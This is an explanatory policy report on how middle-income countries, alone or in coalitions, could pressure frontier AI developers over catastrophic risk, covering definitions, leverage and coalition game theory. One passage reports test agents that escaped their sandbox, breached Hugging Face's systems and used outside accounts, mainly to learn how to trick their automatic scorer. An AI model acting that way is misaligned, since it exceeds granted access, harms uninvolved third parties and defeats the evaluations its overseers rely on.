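# How coalitions of middle-income countries could make and enforce rules on catastrophic AI risk

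## The countries, the risk and what counts as a binding commitment

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from companies in the United States and China, and those two governments can regulate the companies directly. Other governments have to deal with them from outside, though an accident or attack involving one of their models could hurt people anywhere. This is particularly hard for middle-income countries, such as Kenya, India, Brazil and Indonesia, because few of them alone have a market large enough to make a developer change its plans. They may do better together, either through a regional bloc (a standing organisation of neighbouring states with its own decision procedure, such as the African Union or Mercosur) or through a coalition formed for the purpose. What such a group could forbid, require and punish depends on the meaning of a few terms that lawyers, economists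 and AI researchers use differently.

### The risk and the models

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes serious harm to people on a global scale. The harm could come from misuse (such as building a biological weapon with a model's help), loss of human control over an AI system, or the failure of vital systems such as power grids and payment networks. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) uses similar wording, taken from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

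That definition works for research, but a prosecutor would find it hard to apply. California's legislature used numerical thresholds instead. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (listed in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53*, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far below global scale, since 51 deaths or serious injuries in one town would meet it. It also excludes harm that builds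 up slowly over thousands of small incidents, however large the total.

A rule must also specify which models it covers. Legislators have mostly done this using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. California defines it as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model).

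The European Union sets lower compute thresholds than California. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the usual sign of such a model is training compute above 10²³ operations together with an ability to generate language, images or video. Heavier duties begin above 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the official text on the Commission's *Article 51* page. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore carry the heavier European duties but fall outside the Californian law. The Commission can also apply the heavier duties to a model below the threshold, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold should not carry them. A Californian department must review that state's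 definitions by January 2027 and every year after.

An accident during testing can affect outsiders before a model goes on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models, including a research prototype that it never meant to release, could break into computer systems. According to OpenAI (2026), the company had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks and had given them no direct internet access. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with code packages, used it to get online, and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that intruders had accessed internal datasets and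 credentials, that the company had found no tampering with public models, and that it could not identify the culprit. OpenAI found the evidence against its own agents only on 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that about 700 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and a bank in Nairobi or a hospital in Jakarta would have had no more warning than it did.

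The episode also exposes a gap in the definitions. The European definition, quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's prototype arguably fits that exception, although the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for instance when they are essential to a service for others. California goes further and requires large developers to regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a coalition copied only the European wording, its rule might not cover tests like OpenAI's.

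### Which countries

"Middle-income" is a statistical label from the World Bank, which sorts economies every July by gross national income per person. This is the total that a country's residents and businesses earn at home and abroad, divided by its population. The current limits for each income group apply to incomes in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026).

| World Bank group | Income per person, 2025 | Examples |
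|---|---|---|
| Low | up to $1,175 | Rwanda, Uganda, Mozambique |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Kenya, Nigeria, Togo |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Viet Nam |
| High | above $14,375 | Singapore, Chile, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |

The two middle rows together make up the middle-income countries. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries rose a group in July 2026 and none fell. Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Viet Nam became upper-middle-income, and Togo left the low-income group. Viet Nam moved up because its economy grew. Togo did so mostly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7 percent, and Jordan because statisticians found that its economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. Business Today's *World Bank rankings* (2026) confirms that India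 stayed in the lower-middle group. A coalition that based membership on the World Bank's groups could gain or lose a member when a country revised its national accounts.

China is still a middle-income country. Its income per person in 2025 was $14,230, which is $145 below the high-income limit, and Hindustan Times' *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks* reports that it will probably cross that limit in July 2027. China is also a frontier power, a state that hosts developers of frontier models. In any negotiation over those developers, its status as a frontier power matters more than its income level, and China, like the United States, is one of the states whose conduct a coalition would be trying to change.

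In AI policy, "middle power" usually refers to a state that hosts no frontier developer but has weight as a market, a rule-maker or a diplomatic actor. Many such states are rich. ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a country list from a US accreditation body, classifies Singapore, Chile, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as high-income. The list still shows the six countries that moved up this year in their old income groups, but no country moved down, so these four remain high-income. Most "middle power" proposals therefore cover a different set of states from the middle-income countries discussed here, though India and Brazil can appear in both.

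The difference is practical as well as statistical. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) lists the places that set up AI safety institutes (public bodies that study and test advanced models) after the first international AI safety summit in 2023: the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. Every country on the list is high-income. A plan that assumes its members already have a testing institute suits them much better than it suits Kenya or Indonesia.

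"Global South" is a political term with no agreed list of members. Abungu and colleagues included Singapore in 2023. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, excluded both Singapore and China and still counted more than 130 countries. Xi Jinping, however, has said that China will always belong to the Global South. Regional blocs cut across all of these categories. The African Union includes low-income Rwanda and high-income Seychelles, and Mercosur includes high-income Uruguay and upper-middle-income Brazil.

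### From a text to a legal duty

A binding commitment is a duty in force under a treaty or domestic law, with legal consequences for breaching it. Soft law consists of guidelines, declarations and codes in which states say what they expect without creating such a duty. The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy of July 2024 is soft law. The Union's Executive Council endorsed it, but Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe it as non-binding guidance that lays a foundation for a binding regional instrument.

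A treaty becomes binding in stages, and governments can let it stall at any of them. Negotiators first adopt the text, which settles the wording but binds nobody. States then sign. Unless the treaty makes signature sufficient to bind them, signing commits them to very little. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. Most treaties with many parties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified them. Negotiators can also define this participation threshold by the members' combined weight, such as their share of world trade. Once in force, the treaty binds only the states that have ratified it.

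A treaty also doesn't usually bind companies. Companies such as OpenAI can't ratify treaties, so each member state has to turn the treaty into rules that apply to developers. In some countries, a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of national law. In others, including India, parliament normally has to pass a statute before courts will enforce the treaty against a private party. A statute matters even where the treaty becomes law automatically, because a clause requiring governments to "ensure adequate testing" doesn't specify an agency, procedure or fine that a judge could apply.

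Domestic laws can stall too. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a less strict successor on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date. In the EU, companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement, including fines, began only on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties began into compliance.

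The European case also shows that soft law can carry weight when a statute backs it. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them risks a fine. The African Union's strategy has no such statute behind it.

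### Bystanders, and whose harms come first

Most research on governing catastrophic AI risk has looked at the United States, China and Europe. In 2023, Abungu and colleagues challenged what they saw as its underlying assumption, that countries of the Global South can play only a marginal role. They argue that some of these countries, and some coalitions of them, could help determine whether the world gets AI capable of causing a global catastrophe. They mean systems that outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and have strategic awareness. Three of their supporting claims are technical and concern data centres, the human feedback used in training, and the fine-tuning of openly released models. The fourth concerns the part that Global South states have played in making and using multilateral rules.

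The paper's thesis is more careful than its title suggests. Its technical claims are conditional. A country's domestic rules matter more if, say, developers train highly capable models in its data centres, and less if they go elsewhere. The multilateral claim rests on analogy with other fields, as the paper acknowledges. One of the two countries in the abstract is Singapore, which has money and infrastructure that most middle-income countries lack. These countries' influence can also do damage. One possibility the paper raises is that their governments come to see highly capable AI as crucial to their own development, which would give them a reason to resist limits on it.

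However, having influence over a risk is no reason to put it first. Critics argue that a focus on catastrophic risk draws attention away from harms that these countries already suffer. Okolo and Raji describe many of these harms, including dependence on systems whose training data reflect Western conditions, the loss of skilled researchers to richer countries, and limited internet access (37 percent of people in Africa are online, compared with 67 percent worldwide). According to their summary, the African Union's strategy sorts AI risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. These categories include electronic waste, biased systems, unemployment and misinformation, but none is devoted to global catastrophe.

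*Whose Safety?* (2026) has figures that support the complaint. In a set of 2,182 papers on AI safety, none named Black communities, and the share that mentioned harm to people stayed near 11 percent while the field grew more than thirtyfold. But only 28 of the papers, or 1.3 percent, dealt with catastrophic risk, too few to have crowded Black communities out of the literature. Most research in the field examines how models behave, in attacks, outputs and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and leaves out who gets hurt.

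Some replies to the distraction argument address its mechanism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted, which is where neglect of present harms would show up. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the distraction argument premise by premise and finds several links unproven. For example, it suggests that ChatGPT set off both AI investment and worry about existential risk, which is a simpler explanation than the claim that talk of the risk drives investment. It concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while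 recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms.

Other replies deny that the two sets of harms can be separated. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the damage AI already does to societies can make other existential risks worse, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects any sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic and lesser harms. The 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues applies the point most directly to the countries considered here. It starts from weaknesses that many Global South countries already have, such as weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on exporting cheap labour, and examines what much more capable AI would do to them. If companies in rich countries automate the telemarketing and IT work they now send abroad, the countries that built an export industry on that work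 lose the jobs. The paper describes six such dangers, the last of which is AI that escapes human values.

This answer is probably the most persuasive one for a finance minister, but it relies on broadening the subject. Five of the six dangers concern livelihoods, war, repression, manipulation and culture, and requiring developers to test frontier models for loss of control would do little to reduce most of them. It also doesn't settle who would do the work. A ministry with four people who understand machine learning cannot assign all four to evaluate frontier models and also have them check whether a lender's software rejects the wrong borrowers.

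## Working out what leverage the countries have

Leverage is the ability to change what a company or government does by giving it something or taking something away. Middle-income countries have several things that AI developers use, from paying customers to electricity. Their leverage depends partly on how easily developers could replace these assets. If a country supplied 60 percent of some input but buyers could replace it within a month, a threat to withhold it would achieve little. Governments usually describe their assets by size, such as millions of users or megawatts, which doesn't show how replaceable they are.

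A coalition can assess each asset by asking what share of world supply or demand its members hold, how quickly companies could go elsewhere, who would be hurt if the members withheld it, and which law they would use to withhold it. The last question is easy to neglect, but a minister's threat carries little weight if the minister cannot name a statute that allows it. The members should also leave China out of their totals, even though statistics on middle-income countries usually include it.

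### Users and revenue

Middle-income countries account for a large share of AI companies' users. They generated more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Little of that traffic is Chinese, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. India had more than 100 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* compares this with about 800 million worldwide, which would make India one-eighth of the total, but the worldwide figure was some months old, so India's true share was probably a little lower.

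Their share of revenue is almost certainly much smaller, though developers don't publish it by country. Nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Anthropic's Claude models came from outside the United States in September 2025, but Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) names South Korea, Australia and Singapore as places with especially heavy use per person, and all three are rich. Anthropic's prospectus reports $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 but discloses nothing specific about Indian customers, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of its cheaper paid plan in November 2025. Business customers may be worth more, since OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* ranks India among the top five countries for users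 of its API, the interface through which other companies build its models into their own products. India and many other countries charge sales tax on foreign digital services, so their tax offices could work out what each developer earns there.

A company can't replace 100 million Indian users by going elsewhere. It has to comply or leave, and a regulator can force that choice within days by ordering internet providers to block the service. Brazil's Supreme Court did this to the social network X in August 2024, and X paid its fines and appointed a legal representative before the court let it back in October. A block first hurts the students and programmers who lose the service, and some of them would switch to models that nobody has tested. The legal basis is also limited, because data-protection and consumer laws exist to protect local users, and a judge might not accept them as grounds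 for punishing a developer over a dangerous model it uses only internally.

### Data centres that train models and data centres that run them

Training a frontier model ties up a very large number of chips for weeks or months, usually with fast links between them. Running a finished model (inference) involves millions of separate requests, which a company can send to any site with room. Hosting training therefore gives a country more leverage than hosting only inference. A country that hosts training could demand information about a model before its developer finishes it. If the country cuts off the site, the developer can save its progress but needs another cluster of similar size to continue. If a country hosts only inference, the models have already been trained elsewhere, and a company with spare capacity at other sites can reroute its traffic almost immediately.

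Most capacity of either kind is in the United States. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates from public evidence on 9,946 data centres that the United States had 67 percent of AI-oriented capacity in 2024. If companies carry out their published plans, it will have 73 percent in 2030, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom together will have 81 percent. Malaysia, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico would share the other 19 percent with Japan, South Korea, France and all other countries. The inventory probably misses sites where operators publish little (it includes only 2.5 gigawatts for China in 2030), but the undercount would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Growth from this low base is fast. Under the same projections, AI data centres will use 8.1 times as much electricity in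 Malaysia in 2030 as in 2024, and 9.7 times as much in India.

The World Bank reports that in June 2025 all lower-middle-income countries together, including India, had 5 percent of the world's co-location capacity, which is data-centre space that operators rent to other companies. India's own share was therefore at most 5 percent. Upper-middle-income countries had 18 percent, but that includes China.

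A country can also host a data centre without owning the chips inside it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An Oxford study found AI data centres in only 32 countries, and one of its researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *Global Divide*, compares countries that produce computing power to oil producers. The comparison is weak for most hosts because oil states usually own their oil. Malaysia controls the land, the permits and the grid connection, but a foreign company often owns the chips.

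Malaysia is nevertheless the clearest case of a middle-income country with something to withhold. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), from the regional economic monitoring body AMRO, reports that the southern state of Johor went from almost no capacity in 2020 to about 80 percent of the national total in 2024. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) puts the state's operating capacity at 1,110 megawatts in the first half of 2026. Malaysia's trade minister, quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts. That is 21 times Johor's operating capacity, and the gap is mostly projects that companies have yet to build. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) counts only 55 of the 117 as operational.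 An audit should use the capacity in operation, because a country can't switch off data centres that haven't been built.

Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico are further behind. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* overview lists only two sites outside the United States, both in Johor, although its coverage isn't worldwide. Brazil has pledged $4 billion for AI, according to TechRepublic. That is less than a quarter of the estimated cost of one of the Johor sites. Countries that host data centres also depend on American chips. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. Washington can therefore already stop some of the projects a coalition might hope to bargain with.

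Malaysian hosting may matter more to Chinese developers than to American ones. The United States has barred Chinese companies from importing advanced chips directly since 2022, and The Straits Times reports that they have turned to leasing computing power in South-East Asia. They have few good substitutes at home. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But the new American rule also requires data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. If those companies leave, Malaysia loses its best leverage over Chinese developers.

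All this changes Abungu and colleagues' first technical claim in 2023, that developers might train highly capable models in Global South data centres. They pointed to India's public supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world, and to commercial sites above 10 megawatts, then a plausible minimum for training the most capable models. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks now draws 1,037 megawatts. India's supercomputers and most of the 10-megawatt sites are no longer plausible places to train the most capable models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, assumes a shortage of top chips and considers training national models on older chips over longer periods, but these would not be frontier models.

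The claim is now stronger for Malaysia, however, because one site in Johor is the fifth largest by power in Epoch AI's data and is big enough to train a frontier model. It is unknown whether anyone is training one there. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a large site is weak evidence of frontier training. Until a government collects data on how tenants use their chips, it should treat its data centres as running models rather than training them.

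### Minerals for chips and power systems

The countries' largest market shares in the audit are in minerals, but these shares give them some of the weakest leverage. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2025 that Indonesia mined about 60 percent of the world's nickel in 2024. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a low-income country that a coalition might want as a partner, mined about three-quarters of the cobalt. Most nickel goes into stainless steel and batteries, and most cobalt into batteries. AI data centres need some of both, for example in backup power, but AI companies are minor customers. China, a frontier power, holds the leverage on gallium, which some power electronics and specialised chips require, because it produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply. Production of copper, which is used in cables and transformers, is less concentrated, and the largest producer,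 Chile, is a high-income country.

Congo sharply raised cobalt prices by restricting exports. It suspended them in February 2025 and replaced the ban in October with quotas, which allow 96,600 tonnes in 2026, less than half of what it mined in 2024. Battery and car makers had to pay the higher prices, but there is no sign that any AI developer changed its plans. A mine takes well over a decade to develop, so buyers can't quickly turn to new mines, but they can draw on stockpiles or change their battery chemistry.

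A country that restricts exports loses revenue from the first day and takes a legal risk. Indonesia has banned exports of raw nickel ore since 2020, and in 2022 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against it. The ban stayed in place because Indonesia appealed to a body that has too few members to hear cases. Countries can therefore use export law, and it is fairly robust, but it affects the wrong companies.

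### Feedback workers

The 2023 paper's second claim was about countries that supply labour for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, another model learns their preferences, and developers train the original model to produce answers that the other model scores highly. Low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya, Uganda and India did much of this comparison work. Abungu and colleagues suggested that these countries could make highly capable AI more expensive to build by raising wages or taxes in the industry. They conceded that leading companies might simply pay the extra cost.

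Developers would probably pay data labellers more if governments required it. Sama, a contractor that OpenAI used, reportedly paid labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. If a developer employed 10,000 labellers at $16 a day for 250 days a year, doubling their pay would cost it another $40 million a year. That is about a quarter of one percent of what Anthropic earned in the first six months of 2026. A government could demand far more than a doubling, but companies can leave quickly. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut out its Kenyan workers in March 2024, and they lost their income from it.

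Developers also need this labour less than they did. The 2023 paper noted that AI systems could provide some of the feedback. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it trained largely with automatic rewards, such as checks on whether a mathematical answer was right or a program ran. Human judgement still matters where no automatic check exists, but more of that work now requires experts, whom companies can hire in rich countries. Companies rarely disclose who labels their data, so outsiders don't know how the work is currently divided. Looking at AI talent more broadly, the World Bank found that one in five vacancies for generative-AI jobs was in a middle-income country. A coalition could probably make better use of people with these skills as technical staff than in a labour boycott.

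Withholding feedback could also make models less safe, because some of these workers teach models to refuse harmful requests. Labour law would let a government stop that work, but a developer in a hurry might then release a model with less safety training. This claim has weakened more than the other two, but the case for better pay and psychological support doesn't depend on it.

### Developers who adapt open models

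The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Abungu and colleagues argued that people in countries such as India could fine-tune such models into dangerous ones. They cited a technique that cut the memory needed to fine-tune a large model from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, few enough for a single high-end chip. India also had people with the skills to do this. Its developers contributed 24.2 percent of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to a 2022 index that the paper cites.

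This claim is stronger now, mainly because the models available to build on have improved. In 2023 the researchers had to rely on chatbots that, as they acknowledged, imitated ChatGPT's style better than its abilities. DeepSeek published R1's weights in 2025, and OpenAI released its own open-weight models that August. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that it still fell short of the "high" level in the company's safety policy. That result is reassuring about one model from 2025, but it is weak evidence about later, stronger ones. Fine-tuning also remains much cheaper than training a model from scratch.

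It is an unusual source of leverage, though, because the coalition's members have few original models to withhold. High-income countries produced 87 percent of notable AI models, according to the World Bank, and China must account for much of the rest. A developer facing a strict local rule can also easily download the same weights in another country. Members can instead offer to regulate their own developers in exchange for the frontier powers acting on theirs. Some of the law for this already exists. Abungu and colleagues point to Kenya's cybercrime act, which requires even fairly small organisations to report incidents, as a model for requiring developers to report dangerous results. The burden would fall mostly on start-ups and the agency that reads the reports.

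### Votes in international bodies

The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members. That is 69 percent of the 193 states in the General Assembly, just over the two-thirds majority that important decisions require. Not all of the 134 are middle-income, and they often disagree, but a proposal that needs a two-thirds majority will fail if most of them vote against it.

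In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, over American objections. The panel can assess evidence but can't require developers to do anything. Assembly resolutions don't bind states on such matters. Security Council decisions can, but the United States and China each have a veto there.

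The historical cases that Abungu and colleagues collected fit this pattern. Developing countries helped write different duties for rich and poor countries into the UN climate convention, and they secured consensus decision-making in the UN's trade and development conference. They also pressed for fairer reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the five states it recognises as nuclear powers still have their weapons. Votes have shaped institutions much more than they have restrained the strongest members. Voting costs little money, and each body's charter already provides the legal basis for it. But the United States and China can take a subject to a smaller forum, or settle it between themselves, as soon as a vote looks likely to go against them.

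### Ranking the assets

The ranking below is a judgement about pressure on frontier developers in late 2026. It would be different for a coalition without Malaysia or India.

| Asset | Strength | Speed | Cost to the countries using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Users and revenue | Moderate: a large share of use, a small share of income | Days, once a regulator has the power to block | Moderate: local users and businesses lose services |
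| 2. Data-centre hosting | Moderate in Malaysia, weak elsewhere | Immediate at a working site; a replacement takes one to four years | High: future investment may go elsewhere |
| 3. Votes | Moderate over institutions, weak over companies | Months to years | Low in money |
| 4. Control of open-model developers | Weak as a threat, useful as an offer | A year or more to pass rules | Low to moderate: start-ups and regulators pay |
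| 5. Minerals | Weak against AI companies, despite large shares | Months, while buyers use up stocks | High: lost export income and trade disputes |
| 6. Feedback labour | Weak and declining | Weeks for companies to leave | High for the workers |

### A worked case: one site in Johor

DayOne Nusajaya is a data-centre campus in Johor Bahru. Suppose Malaysia required anyone planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold for a frontier model) to report it and submit safety tests. Suppose it also threatened to cut the campus's power if a tenant refused.

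Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company statements that the site has the computing power of 584,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. In May 2026, Josh You put the world total at around 20 million and OpenAI's total at roughly 1.7 million, so the site has just under 3 percent of the world's computing power and about a third as much as OpenAI. The site's peak speed is 1.16 × 10²¹ operations a second at low precision. At 30 percent of that speed, a developer would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. This assumes that fast links connect the buildings, which is uncertain. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

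Replacing the site would take much longer. Builders began clearing land in June 2023, had two buildings running by the end of 2024 and reached the present size in October 2026, after 40 months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for gigawatt-scale sites, so this one was near the slow end. The tenant also couldn't easily rent space nearby, since TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) gives a vacancy rate of 0.7 percent for Johor's co-location space. It might find room in another country, or ship the chips out, but Malaysia already controls exports of advanced American chips.

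The Nusajaya site cost an estimated $17.9 billion. Spread evenly over five years, that is $9.8 million a day, so a 90-day shutdown would waste about $880 million of capital. This estimate is too high in one respect, because the buildings will last longer than five years, but it also leaves out lost sales. Malaysia's losses would come later and are harder to estimate. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, and The Business Times reports $4.4 billion in data-centre construction contracts during the year. If a shutdown drove away a fifth of that work for one year, Malaysian builders would lose about $880 million in contracts, as much as the capital wasted at the site. A reporting duty backed by fines would put far less at risk than a power cut.

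The plan faces a legal obstacle. The Strategic Trade Act 2010 lets Malaysia control the movement of chips, but training a model doesn't involve moving them. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the trade minister, speaking on 12 November 2026, couldn't see which law would justify investigating another company if it had bought chips for its own data centres. The government plans to make operators disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that this will cover only chips under American export controls, and that the ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' customers in China. A co-location operator may not know who ultimately uses the machines either.

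Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Abungu and colleagues proposed several duties that the bill could include, such as reports on large training runs, identity checks on customers who rent computing power, and random inspections. The government would also need an explicit power to suspend a site that refused to comply. Without these clauses, officials could count the chips at Nusajaya but would have no clear right to ask what was being trained on them.

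## Choosing the members and the size of the coalition

Even a country with leverage may prefer to let others use theirs. If India and Brazil force a developer to test its models for catastrophic risk, Malaysia also becomes safer, without having to upset data-centre investors. This free riding helps explain why treaties that protect everyone tend to have either few members or weak duties. A coalition's founders need to deal with it before they decide whom to invite.

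### Why large coalitions lose members

Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) models treaties that no outside authority enforces. In a simplified version, acting costs a country *c* and gives every country, including those that do nothing, a benefit *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no country acts alone. Countries that sign a treaty decide together, and *k* of them will act only if *k* × *b* is at least *c*. The size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number *k* that meets this condition.

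Suppose that *c* is 10 and *b* is 3. Ten divided by three is 3.33, so the stable coalition has four members.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (acting would give −1) | 0 | Nobody acts |
| 4 | 2 | 0, because the other three stop | All four stay |
| 5 | 5 | 12, because the other four carry on | One leaves |
| 6 | 8 | 15, because the other five carry on | One leaves |

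A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would lose its gain of 2. A fifth member would get 5 by staying and 12 by leaving, because the other four would still act. In a world of ten such countries, four would act and six would free ride, for a total gain of 80, compared with 200 if all ten acted.

Greater danger doesn't necessarily bring in more members. If *b* rises from 3 to 6, two countries are enough to make action worthwhile, so the stable coalition shrinks to two. Barrett concludes that a very large group can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains from it are small. The exception is when the benefit is so large that a country gains from acting alone. He argues that this was true of the ozone layer, since every industrial country would have wanted to ban the harmful chemicals even if no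 other country did.

Models with more realistic costs give similarly small numbers. Harstad's survey of work on climate agreements, *On International Cooperation* (2024), finds that under common assumptions at most three countries take part, and that less demanding agreements can attract more members. A duty to report large training runs should therefore attract more countries than a ban on them, though it would prevent less. Splitting the world into regional treaties doesn't obviously help either. According to VoxEU, Barrett's result still holds when a large number of countries can form two agreements instead of one. A second agreement also creates a new risk of failure, because members of each may want to switch to the other.

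### Making it costly to stay out

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club whose members would put a minimum price on carbon emissions and penalise countries that stayed out by charging a uniform tariff on imports from them. In his simulations, coalitions without penalties achieved very little, while a fairly low tariff brought in most countries when the carbon price was $50 a ton or less.

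The same idea works in the simple model. A country that leaves a coalition of five saves its cost (*c* = 10) but loses the benefit from its own action (*b* = 3), so it gains 7. A penalty *t* keeps it in if *t* is at least *c* − *b*, which is 7 here. With a penalty of 7, a country that leaves gets 12 − 7 = 5, the same as if it had stayed. The same penalty would hold together a coalition of any size, because the gain from leaving is always 7 if the others stay. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with countries outside it, and Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free riders.

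But 7 is a minimum, because a frontier power could reward a country for leaving. If the reward were worth 4, the penalty would have to be 11. Chatham House describes a similar strategy, in which a middle power commits fully to one superpower's AI systems in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The size of the penalty also depends on who imposes it. An outsider might lose 1 if four small markets shut it out, but far more than 7 if India and the EU did. Nordhaus adds that a successful club must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to its own members. A coalition whose sanctions would badly hurt its own members doesn't meet that condition, and outsiders will probably know it.

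### How AI differs from the model

The countries in Barrett's model are identical, but real countries differ greatly in what they can do about AI. Most middle-income countries have no frontier developer to restrain, so they contribute by putting pressure on developers elsewhere. That pressure doesn't rise by the same amount, 3 in the table, with every new member. A company might ignore a testing rule in Kenya, and still ignore it when Ghana joins, but comply once India does. This can make large members easier to keep. If India knows that the rule will collapse without its support, it is in the same position as one of the four members in the table, while Ghana is more like the fifth because its leaving would change little.

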